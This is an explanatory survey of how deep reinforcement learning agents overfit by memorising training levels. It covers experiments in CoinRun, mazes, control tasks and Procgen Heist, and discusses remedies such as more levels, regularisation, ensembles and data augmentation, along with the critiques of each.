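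Larger networks often generalised better here too, but the benefit depended on the activation function, the non-linear step between layers. Extra layers helped in CartPole with the tanh function, and extra width helped in Swimmer with ReLU. Deep tanh networks sometimes trained badly, as in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Residual layers, which add their output to their input instead of replacing it, made training more stable and improved generalisation.

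Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the opposite in a simulation. As the policy grew from 66,000 parameters to 1.1 million, the average generalization gap rose from 0.20 to 0.42, with a slight dip along the way. Their agents saw the true state, with no misleading background, and the 128 training episodes differed from the test episodes only in random disturbances. The bigger networks may have fitted those disturbances more closely. Extra parameters could plausibly help with one source of overfitting and hurt with another, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

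### What theory can predict

Song and colleagues take their upper limit on the generalisation gap from Wang and colleagues. With m training levels, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{gap} \le \mathrm{Rad}_m(R_\Pi) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

The second term is the ordinary uncertainty of judging by a small sample, and it shrinks as levels are added. The first is the Rademacher complexity of Π, the set of policies that training could choose from:

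$$\mathrm{Rad}_m(R_\Pi) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\sigma}\Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\big(\sigma_1 R_{\theta_1}(\pi) + \dots + \sigma_m R_{\theta_m}(\pi)\big)\Big]$$

The complexity measures how well policies in Π can fit random marks. A coin toss gives each training level a mark σ of +1 or −1, and we search Π for the policy whose returns best match the marks, high on the plus levels and low on the minus levels. The complexity is the score of the best match, averaged over many draws of levels and coin tosses. A policy that recognises levels from the background can do well on an arbitrary selection of them and badly on the rest, so a set with many such policies has a high complexity.

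A policy that ignores g_θ earns the same return on every level, because nothing else differs between them. Song and colleagues put the complexity of a set of such policies at zero, which is exact if the policies all earn the same return. If some earn more than others, a small term remains, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. In an ordinary game the complexity is much harder to interpret, since a change of layout also changes the return.

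The bound assumes that returns stay within fixed limits and that levels are independent random draws. It holds for every policy in Π at once, which matters because the trained policy depends on the training levels. But it is of little practical use without an estimate of the complexity. For smooth environments, Wang and colleagues derive an estimate that grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and they acknowledge that it can't explain why very large networks generalise well. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) controls the same quantity in much the same way, by assuming smoothness and a limit on the parameters.

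Many bounds for ordinary machine learning use the sizes of a network's weights instead of their number. Song and colleagues tried several on their deep linear policies. A typical one multiplies together the sizes (norms) of all the layers, then multiplies the result by a sum that allows for how many weights are effectively in use, such as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j} \frac{\lVert K_i \rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_i \rVert^2}$$

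The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the weights in a layer, and the denominator is the square of the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. For an orthogonal layer of 100 × 100 weights the ratio is 100, so each extra layer can add a lot to the sum. The real gap shrank as layers were added, while these bounds grew. For width, only one of the products tested, based on the nuclear norm, fell along with the gap. A bound that rises as the gap falls may still be valid, but nobody can use it to predict which of two policies will generalise better.

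### Showing only the background

To test networks that process images, Song and colleagues turned the state into a picture of 84 × 84 pixels. A random network generated half of the picture from f, and another, different on each level, generated the other half from g_θ. The researchers compared NatureCNN and IMPALA, the networks from the Sonic experiments, with IMPALA-LARGE, a version of IMPALA with more residual layers. IMPALA-LARGE generalised best and NatureCNN worst, the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The pictures looked nothing like a game, so the ranking can't depend only on how well a network suits ordinary game graphics.

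They then tested for memorisation by removing f and showing the agent only g_θ. No single rule for interpreting g_θ works on every level.

In the linear problem it's easy to see how a policy could do this. If the background matrices W₁ to W_m are orthogonal to one another, the policy can add together the right weights for each level:

$$K_2 = P\left(W_1^\top + W_2^\top + \dots + W_m^\top\right)$$

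On level 1, every term except the first gives zero, so the agent responds correctly, and the same holds for the other training levels. On a new level whose matrix is orthogonal to all of these, the agent does nothing. The policy needs no separate step to identify the level. With 10 numbers in the state and 1,000 in the background, it can fit 100 levels, and a larger background allows more.

Song and colleagues ran the image version of the test with LQR as the underlying task:

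| Network | Parameters | Levels memorised | Smallest number it failed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | none shown | 2 |

The exact limits are uncertain because the experiment covered only a few numbers of levels. NatureCNN's limit could be anywhere from 30 to 49. Still, the ranking is the reverse of the one expected from the parameter counts. The Swimmer task showed no such sharp cut-off, but NatureCNN again memorised best and IMPALA-LARGE worst.

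Song and colleagues' explanation is that the residual layers act as implicit regularisation. A network may be able to represent separate responses for each level, yet be very unlikely to learn them by gradient descent. IMPALA has only 4% more parameters than NatureCNN but memorised far fewer levels, so the arrangement of the layers probably matters more than their total size. The networks that memorised least also generalised best when both halves of the picture were visible. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from only three networks.

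IMPALA-LARGE may also have been hard to train on these pictures. If it failed even on a single level, the problem would have nothing to do with memorising, but the LQR test doesn't include that run. IMPALA-LARGE performed well when both halves were visible, so it can learn from such pictures in general, although one half of those pictures always used the same code.

The Swimmer result also has a weakness, because a high score on such a task needn't mean that the agent has learned to use its observations, let alone memorised them. Zhang and colleagues trained some agents on camera images of Swimmer and three other MuJoCo bodies, and others on random noise alone. The agents that saw noise did just as well. The agents with real images may have learned rather little, since an agent that sees only noise can't time its movements to its body. Song and colleagues' pictures, which came from exact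 joint positions and speeds, may be easier to learn from than camera images. The LQR test avoids this weakness, because an agent that can't see the state can't know which direction to push.

### From artificial backgrounds to games

The experiments show that changing the observations is enough to produce a generalisation gap, even when the task stays the same. It is harder to tell how much this contributes to the gap in a real game.

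In the model, the semantic features and the background always occupy the same inputs, or the same halves of the picture. In a game they move and overlap, so the same pixel can show an enemy at one moment and a cloud at another. A network can't learn to ignore the background there by switching off a fixed set of inputs, which may make the problem harder. Song and colleagues call their fixed arrangement a simplification and propose future work on a version that changes over time.

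In other respects, the danger may be greater in the model than in practice. In the linear tasks, the model's backgrounds reveal the whole state, whereas Sonic's clouds show only how far he has travelled. The background can also be much larger than the useful part of the observation, and is ten times as large by default.

Song and colleagues checked one of their findings in a game. They fed small images from CoinRun into plain networks of different depths and widths, and the larger networks again scored better, even though the layout changes from level to level and objects move. But they trained these agents on an unlimited supply of levels, which left little opportunity to memorise any of them, so the larger networks may just have learned the game better.

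## CoinRun: how many levels it takes to stop memorising

The CoinRun agents in Song and colleagues' last experiment had an unlimited supply of levels. Cobbe and colleagues built the game so that they could vary the number of training levels. They trained otherwise identical agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to a practically unlimited number, and measured how the generalisation gap shrank as that number grew.

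### The game

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Between them are pits and both fixed and moving obstacles, and touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so an agent's average return depends only on the share of levels it completes. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. A perfect player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to complete a level.

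The seed determines everything about a level, including its graphics and which of three difficulty settings it has. The difficulty setting affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. For the graphics, *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles.

Background, ground and character alone allow 1,020 combinations. If the generator picks them evenly and independently, about 90 of 100 training levels have a unique combination, so an agent could identify most levels from these three features. With 4,000 levels, about four share each combination, and the agent would also need the layout to tell them apart.

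The agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image centred on the character, so most of the level is off screen. A still image doesn't capture movement, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the top left corner that show the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

Their experiment varied layout and graphics together, so the gap they measured reflects both visual shortcuts and memorised layouts. The later version of CoinRun in Procgen has settings that could help separate these effects. *ARROW* (2026) uses them to turn CoinRun into a series of tasks for one agent, for example by removing the backgrounds or restricting the themes. Training agents on the same 500 levels with and without backgrounds would show how much of the gap the backgrounds cause.

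### From 100 levels to an endless supply

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million timesteps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth played a level generated from one of 2³² random seeds in each episode, so it almost never saw a level twice. They then scored each agent over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones, and repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

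A run contains roughly 2 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels therefore plays each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times. (In their plain-language account, Cobbe and colleagues put the range at thousands to millions of times, which doesn't fit their own total.)

The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with the two networks from the Sonic experiments.

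| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, unseen | Gap | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
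| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

With IMPALA, the gap between training and test performance nearly closes between 4,000 and 8,000 training levels, while a small gap remains with NatureCNN even at 16,000. Both networks need far more levels than the 47 in the Sonic benchmark.

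NatureCNN completes 99.5% of its training levels when it has 100 of them, but only 90.9% when every level is new. The amount of training is the same in both cases, so some of its success on the 100 levels must be specific to those levels rather than the result of general skill.

Still, the agents trained on 100 levels completed 67% of the unseen ones, so they had not merely memorised. Some CoinRun levels are easy, though, and an agent that just runs right and jumps may complete a number of them. A random agent's score would help to show how much skill the 67% represents, but Cobbe and colleagues don't give one.

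Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game in which the agent must explore to find several coins. The training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply, while the score on unseen levels climbed from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9. Presumably the agent could not memorise 1,600 levels well, but also could not learn the game from so few. The researchers attribute the later rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum when there are enough of them. In a third game, made of random mazes, a gap of more than 5 points between the two scores remained at 32,000 levels. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends heavily on the game.

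*Stack more levels* (2026) reports similar curves for PPO agents that play Mario in three styles, tested on 1,000 unseen levels. As the training set grew from 100 levels to 50,000, the win rate of the agent that runs for the finish rose from 9.1% to 64.8%, and the coin collector's rose from 20.2% to 85.5%. The agent that hunts enemies peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000. The paper tentatively suggests that this agent got worse because total training time was fixed, so each of the 50,000 levels got fewer visits, and fighting may take more practice than running. Infrequent visits don't always hurt, however, since CoinRun agents did best when they saw each level only once.

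### Which networks generalise

IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels completes more unseen levels than NatureCNN trained on an unlimited supply, so part of its lead comes from playing better in general, not from memorising less. The gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels is a fairer measure of memorisation. At 500 levels, it is 19 points for IMPALA and 27 for NatureCNN. At 100 levels, the two networks are equally bad. IMPALA-LARGE, which has five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still, but even larger networks brought diminishing returns.

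Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designs from image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. The maximum return is 10, and they rounded scores to the nearest half point.

| Network | Training | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| Inception-v4, ShakeShake | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| IMPALA-LARGE with batch normalisation, MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
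| ResNet-101 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| NASNet-CIFAR | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| AlexNet, CifarNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| VGG-A, VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Relational Memory Core | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Thirteen networks have the same perfect training score, but their returns on unseen levels range from 3.0 to 6.5, so nobody could have picked the best one from the training results. Extra depth alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers score about the same.

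The network at the bottom, Relational Memory Core, has no convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the picture) and instead uses attention to compare parts of the raw image. Song and colleagues conclude that good generalisation here depends largely on the right convolutional design. The comparison is not quite even, though, because they scaled the pictures to either 32 × 32 or 224 × 224 pixels depending on the network. Relational Memory Core got the small version, which has a quarter of the original pixels, and its poor result may simply be due to the lost detail.

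### Regularisation and random actions

Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on IMPALA agents trained on 500 levels. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, noticeably reduced the generalisation gap and worked best at a strength of 10⁻⁴. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a smaller effect, even at its best rate of 10%, and needed twice as much training.

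Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch of images. This also adds a little noise, because the result for one image depends on the others in its batch. Cutout covers several rectangles of the image with random colours. Both gave a clear improvement.

Two ways of making the agent's actions more random each improved generalisation more than any of the other remedies. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's choices with random actions in one version, and in another they increased PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. Like sticky actions, both changes disrupt memorised sequences, and they also make the agent visit more of each level. The researchers expect a smaller benefit in games that are already random.

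Combining cutout, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, and adding random actions to the other methods helped little. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the methods address similar causes of poor generalisation.

### Why reusing levels rewards a speedrun

In the corridor example, the colour rule and the map rule scored equally well in training, but in a game like CoinRun, memorising can earn a higher training score. This is the central argument of *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020).

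Suppose the character stands at the edge of a pit and the landing place is off screen. On a new level, the agent should move carefully until it can see the landing place. An agent that has played the level thousands of times can take a running jump, because it has learned that nothing dangerous is there. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speedrunning, in which people race through a game after memorising its hazards. Moving faster increases the agent's return because later rewards count for less. With their discount factor of γ = 0.99, a coin reached five steps sooner is worth about 5% more.

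The argument starts from the fact that a level is deterministic. When every level is new, the agent's history (what it has seen and done so far in the episode) can only help it estimate the current situation, such as the character's speed. In a fixed set I of training levels, the history also reveals which level the agent is on:

$$T^I(s_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = \sum_{i \in I} p(i \mid H_t, I)\; T^i(s_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t)$$

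Here H is the history, a is the action, and Tⁱ gives the next state on level i, which is fully determined by the level and the actions. At first many levels fit the history, so the future is uncertain. Once only one fits, the agent can predict everything that follows. A policy that uses this knowledge does at least as well as the best general policy on the training levels, but no better across all levels.

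The agent can identify a level by its background or its layout. For example, only one training level may have two enemies before the first platform. Hiding the backgrounds would therefore not be enough to stop memorisation. Removing the agent's memory isn't always an option either, because the agent may need its history to work out things that a single image doesn't show.

Bertran and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a kind of slot machine. Say it has ten levers, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the other nine 30%. The best general policy always pulls the good lever and wins 60% of the time. But if one training level fixes all the outcomes in advance, there is a winning lever at nearly every step, with probability

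$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.7^9 \approx 0.98$$

An agent that memorises a winning lever for each step wins 98% of the time in training. If it picks at random where several levers win, repeating its choices on a new level wins only about 36% of the time. Training would still select this agent over the general policy.

They also derive an upper limit on the average gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n}\; MI(I;\pi)}$$

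The left side is the average difference between the policy's value on the n training levels and its value over all levels. C is the width of the range of possible values, and MI is the mutual information between the training set and the finished policy, which measures how much one could learn about the training levels from the policy. (In the limit that Garcin and colleagues derived, the information concerns which training level is on screen.)

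If this information stays constant, quadrupling the number of levels halves the limit. If the agent memorises something about every level, the information can grow in proportion to n, in which case adding levels doesn't lower the limit. In practice the limit is loose. With C = 10 and 500 levels, it reaches the full 10 points at 250 nats of information, which is less than one bit per level. A network can easily store more than that, and above that amount the limit is uninformative.

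### A vote among ten policies

Their remedy makes it hard for an agent to act on knowledge of a single level. They split 500 CoinRun levels into ten groups and train ten small policies, one per group, on top of a shared network that processes the images. While playing, the agent averages the action probabilities of all ten policies. If one policy has memorised a risky jump and gives it a probability of 95%, while the other nine give it 5% each, the average is 14% and the agent rarely makes the jump. If all ten policies give a jump a high probability, the average stays high.

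All the agents in the table use IMPALA with batch normalisation and a memory layer. The last column shows how many more frames an agent took than the baseline on the training levels it completed. Episodes last 45 to 50 frames on average.

| Method | Return on the 500 training levels | Return on unseen levels | Extra frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | – |
| L2 penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 1.3 |
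| L2 penalty and cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 3.3 |
| ensemble of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 | 2.7 |
| unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 4.7 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels performs best on unseen levels, but the baseline beats it on the 500 levels the baseline trained on. The baseline is also nearly 5 frames faster on those 500 levels, compared with only 1.5 frames faster on unseen levels. Both results fit the speedrun argument. The time difference has a standard deviation of about 8 frames across levels, but an average over hundreds of levels should be fairly reliable.

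The ensemble closes about half the gap between the baseline and the agent with unlimited levels. Its lead over L2 with cutout is only 0.24 points, not much more than the reported uncertainty of about 0.2 on each score. When Bertran and colleagues had each policy in an ensemble play its own levels without the vote, the ensemble did worse on unseen levels, so averaging during play seems important to the method.

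The L2 penalty alone hardly helped here, although Cobbe and colleagues found it useful. It was only a fifth as strong as their best setting, and the baseline already had batch normalisation, which may have reduced overfitting.

### Changing the picture but not the action

Data augmentation changes the training images in ways that shouldn't change the correct action. It works like the extra level in the corridor example, which broke the link between colour and treasure.

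Lee and colleagues pass each picture through a convolutional layer with random weights before the agent sees it. The layer replaces every pixel with a random mixture of the colours around it, which changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes and positions. They draw new weights at every training iteration and leave the picture unaltered 10% of the time. The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}}\bigl(f(s)\bigr) + \beta\,\bigl\lVert h(f(s)) - h(s) \bigr\rVert^2$$

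Here, s is the original picture, f(s) is the altered one, and h is the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer. The first term is the usual training loss, calculated on the altered picture. The second term, weighted by β = 0.002, penalises the network for representing the two pictures differently.

To test the method, the researchers trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then changed only the background, so the actions that had worked in training would still have worked.

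| Training method | Success, original background (%) | Success, new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 34.6 |
| with dropout | 100 | 25.3 |
| with L2 penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 |
| with batch normalisation | 93.3 | 31.5 |
| with cutout | 100 | 41.9 |
| with altered brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
| with random filters | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| with random filters and the second loss term | 100 | 78.1 |

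This is strong evidence that the PPO agent's actions depend on the background. It doesn't show that the agent used the background as a cue, since an unfamiliar picture may simply have confused the network. The L2 penalty and batch normalisation didn't help, perhaps because relying on the background never fails within a single level. Random filters more than doubled the success rate, and the second loss term added little. In a larger CoinRun test with unseen graphics and layouts, agents trained with the method completed 58.7% of levels, against 39.8% for those trained with cutout.

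Training PPO directly on altered pictures causes a technical problem, which Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to fix. PPO compares how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was under the old one. If the new policy sees an altered picture and the old one saw the original, the ratio changes even when the policy hasn't. Their method, DrAC, calculates the PPO objective on the original pictures and subtracts two penalties:

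$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Bigl( KL\bigl[\pi(a \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid f(s))\bigr] + \bigl(V(s) - V(f(s))\bigr)^2 \Bigr)$$

KL measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. It is zero if the agent acts the same way on both pictures. If the agent jumps 90% of the time on the original picture but 50% of the time on the altered one, and otherwise runs, the penalty is 0.37. The last term penalises differences in the critic's prediction V between the two pictures.

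Across the 16 Procgen games, using the best alteration for each game without the penalties raised the average score on unseen levels 31% above plain PPO. Adding the penalties increased the gain to 38%, and a version that chose the alteration automatically during training reached 40%. Scores on the training levels also rose, by nearly 20%.

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, alter the network's internal features instead of the picture. After the last convolutional layer, the features form a coarse grid in which a cell may stand for something like an enemy or a platform. During training, their method, CLOP, goes through the cells in random order and, with some probability, swaps each with a neighbour. Everything in a cell moves together, so features shift slightly but don't break up. If jumping is right when an enemy is in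 one place, it is probably still right when the enemy is a little to the side. They apply the swaps only to the actor and turn them off after training.

CLOP shrank the gap between training scores and scores on unseen levels in 15 of the 16 Procgen games, and by 30% on average across all 16. It had little room to improve CoinRun, where plain PPO trained on Procgen's 200 easy levels already scored 10.0 in training and 9.0 on unseen levels. CLOP raised the score on unseen levels to 9.1, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. In CaveFlyer and Plunder, scores on unseen levels fell, but the gap still shrank because training scores fell further.

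### When augmentation removes too much

Every alteration to the picture rests on an assumption about what doesn't matter. Raileanu and colleagues give the example of mirroring the picture, which makes left look like the correct direction when the reward still favours moving right. Turning the picture grey would make the green and purple goals of the Frozen T-Maze hard to tell apart. In CoinRun, small squares in the picture indicate the agent's speed. Cutout sometimes covers these squares, and a random filter changes their colours, so penalising an agent for reacting to such changes could teach it to ignore its own speed.

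A method can therefore work in one game and fail badly in another. In Bertoin and Rachelson's comparison on unseen levels, the random filters of Lee and colleagues scored 9.3 in CoinRun, slightly above PPO's 9.0. In StarPilot, a shooting game, they scored 8.8 against PPO's 36.1, and in BigFish 0.6 against 4.3. The filters may hide small objects or colours that the agent needs, or make the game too hard to learn, but the cause can't be determined from these scores. Raileanu and colleagues found that choosing alterations at random improved on PPO by only 3% on average, so most of the benefit depends on choosing the right one for the game.

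Changing a level's colours and textures leaves its layout intact, so an agent can still recognise the level, for example by the two enemies before the first platform, and complete it quickly from memory.

### Predicting generalisation from the weights

Training scores are a poor guide to overfitting, so researchers have looked for signs of it inside the network. Song and colleagues tried margins, which measure how far the chosen action's score exceeds the next best, and divided them by various measures of the size of the network's weights. Larger networks generalised better, but their size measures grew so much that the adjusted margins shrank.

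In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to make the prediction. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and measured each agent's average return on 500 unseen levels. The second network then learned to predict this return from simple statistics of an agent's weights, such as their variance and percentiles in each layer. Its predictions correlated at 0.57 with the measured returns, accounting for about a third of the variation. For a network given the raw weights, the correlation was 0.42. In a simpler grid game, both correlations were around 0.9.

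They then added the predicted score to PPO's objective, so that training favoured weights predicted to generalise. In both games, the modified PPO scored higher on unseen levels than standard PPO, averaged over 30 agents.

It is less clear what the predictor detects. Each of the 3,000 CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 timesteps, against 256 million in the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, so many had probably learned little of the game. Weights tend to spread out as a network learns, so the predictor may partly measure how much each agent had learned. It also predicts the return on unseen levels, not the gap between training and unseen levels, so an agent that plays badly everywhere could get the same low prediction as one that has memorised its training levels. Testing the predictor on agents with equal training scores would show whether it distinguishes memorisation from a lack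 of skill.

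## Mazes and Heist: memorising layouts

An agent can recognise a CoinRun level by its scenery or its layout. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes with no scenery. Each agent received plain grids that marked the walls, the objects and its own position, so it could tell two mazes apart only by where things were.

### How many mazes an agent can memorise

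Each maze contains five objects. Two add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and a key adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 0.01 for walking into a wall and 1 for failing to take the key within 200 steps. A perfect agent scores 2.1, while a random agent tends to score below zero because it runs out of time. The easiest mazes are empty rooms of 9 × 9 squares. The harder ones are 13 × 13, with either scattered blocks or walls that form tunnels.

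Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that plays several games in parallel. The best agents reached the maximum score on their training mazes in every case. Their scores on unseen mazes depended heavily on the number of training mazes, and agents trained on only ten did badly in all three types of maze.

To measure how much the agents could memorise, the researchers randomised the rewards. In each training maze, every object's reward switched sign with probability p, so a diamond might subtract a point and a bomb might add one. The maze's seed determined the switches, so the rewards were the same on every visit. At p = ½, an object's type doesn't predict whether its reward is positive or negative, so an agent can do well only by recognising the maze and remembering which objects to collect. This is a slightly weaker test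 of memorisation than showing an agent only the background, because skill at navigating one maze still helps in others.

The table gives scores in the empty rooms, averaged over the best three of 20 training runs. The unseen mazes always had normal rewards.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, unseen | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
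| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorised the rewards of 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. Each maze has only five reward signs to remember, so the signs for all 1,000 would fit in about 600 bytes, although the agent also has to recognise each maze. A larger network raised the score on 10,000 random mazes from 1.2 to 1.6.

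When there was a general rule to learn, the same kind of network learned it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes with normal rewards scored 2.0 on unseen ones. With p = 0.2, most objects follow the normal rule and the rest are exceptions. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes scored 2.0 in training but only 1.1 on unseen mazes. With 10,000 training mazes, they scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on unseen mazes. The agents seem to have memorised the exceptions when there were few enough of them, and to have played worse on new mazes as a result.

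Zhang and colleagues also compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which don't reuse the same filters across the picture. After training on 1,000 normal mazes, the convolutional agents scored 2.0 on unseen mazes and the fully connected ones 1.6. Reusing filters suits a game in which a diamond is worth the same wherever it is. The larger convolutional networks memorised random mazes best but did about as well as the smaller ones on unseen normal mazes. In Song and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the networks that memorised least generalised best.

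### Why random starts and sticky actions miss it

Sticky actions exposed the Brute, which replays a fixed list of moves. Zhang and colleagues checked whether sticky actions, or starting the agent at a random place in the maze, would also reveal memorisation in agents with neural networks.

When used in training, neither stopped agents from learning the random rewards of the empty rooms almost perfectly, and scores on unseen mazes improved only a little. Using both together made large numbers of mazes with blocks harder to memorise, but had little effect on training scores in the tunnels.

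Sticky actions also often failed to reveal memorisation in trained agents. One agent, trained on ten tunnel mazes, picked up an object near its starting point in an unseen maze and then stayed in that corner until time ran out. In a training maze with sticky actions, it still collected everything of value, just more slowly. When a repeated action moved it off its route, it stepped back onto it. Unlike the Brute, it had learned what to do at each position on and around its route, so small deviations made little difference.

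This agent got nearly the maximum score in a training maze even with 99% stickiness. In the version of sticky actions that Zhang and colleagues mainly used, the game carries out the move the agent chose one step earlier. At 99%, this delays almost every move by one step, and a move chosen one square ago usually still leads the right way. Another version repeats the last move the game carried out, which at 99% leaves the agent standing still almost all the time, so good and bad agents failed alike.

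Starting the agent in a different part of the same training maze exposed its memorisation. It got stuck in a corner and finished with a score of −1.34. But random starts did not expose memorisation in an agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. This agent had learned to find its way from anywhere, and it remembered which objects gave rewards in each training maze. Only a test on unseen mazes could reveal this.

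### Random rewards in control tasks

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on simulated control tasks. In these tasks, the seed determines only how the system starts or where its target is. The researchers divided the possible states into three ranges, for example by the angle of the pole in CartPole. With some probability, they multiplied the reward in each range by a random number between −1 and 1. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers.

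With one training seed, agents learned the random rewards, both in CartPole and in Thrower, where a robot arm throws a ball into a box. With 100 seeds they could not memorise them and learned the true reward instead, for as long as enough of it was left. (CartPole is a rather forgiving test, because an agent that prolongs the episode to collect random positive rewards also does well at the normal task.)

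A hundred seeds is far fewer than the 1,000 mazes that the other agents memorised. One likely reason is that a maze's layout stays in view throughout the episode. A balancing pole soon passes through much the same angles and speeds wherever it started, so the agent has little to recognise the seed by. The problem returned in another test that used images, in which an agent uncovered a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to name it. When the researchers assigned labels at random, a large enough network still memorised all 10,000 training images.

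### Heist and the usual Procgen test

*History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Heist as a Procgen game in which the agent starts in a maze and must collect a gem behind a network of locked doors. The agent earns 10 points for collecting the gem and no points for anything else.

On Procgen's easy setting, researchers commonly train an agent on the recommended 200 levels for 25 million timesteps, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents on the hard setting needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap, so an agent trained on only 200 levels has ample opportunity to memorise them.

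As in CoinRun, a Heist agent may recognise a level by its textures or its layout, and its scores alone can't show which.

### Comparing with random play

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) argues that a generalization gap means little without the random floor, the return from random play on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, then studied three of the games at 25 million steps. The table shows the results for Heist.

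| Heist | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| PPO, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| PPO, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

At 25 million steps, the agents collected the gem in 69% of attempts on training levels but only 30% on held-out ones, where random play collected it in 32%. The agents' held-out return of 3.00 is therefore indistinguishable from chance, though it might look like modest skill without the random baseline. The random agent's results also differ a little between the two sets of levels, perhaps because one set is slightly easier or perhaps by luck.

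Random play is also a weak baseline. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that could not see the screen and used their scores as the bottom of each game's scale. That score is 3.5 for Heist at the easy setting, so agents that cannot see the maze may do at least as well as Keshari's agents did on held-out levels, though the two studies ran their tests differently.

The extra training steps may not be the only reason the training return rose. The agents trained for 25 million steps also played 256 games in parallel instead of 16, which meant larger batches of experience and fewer updates to the network.

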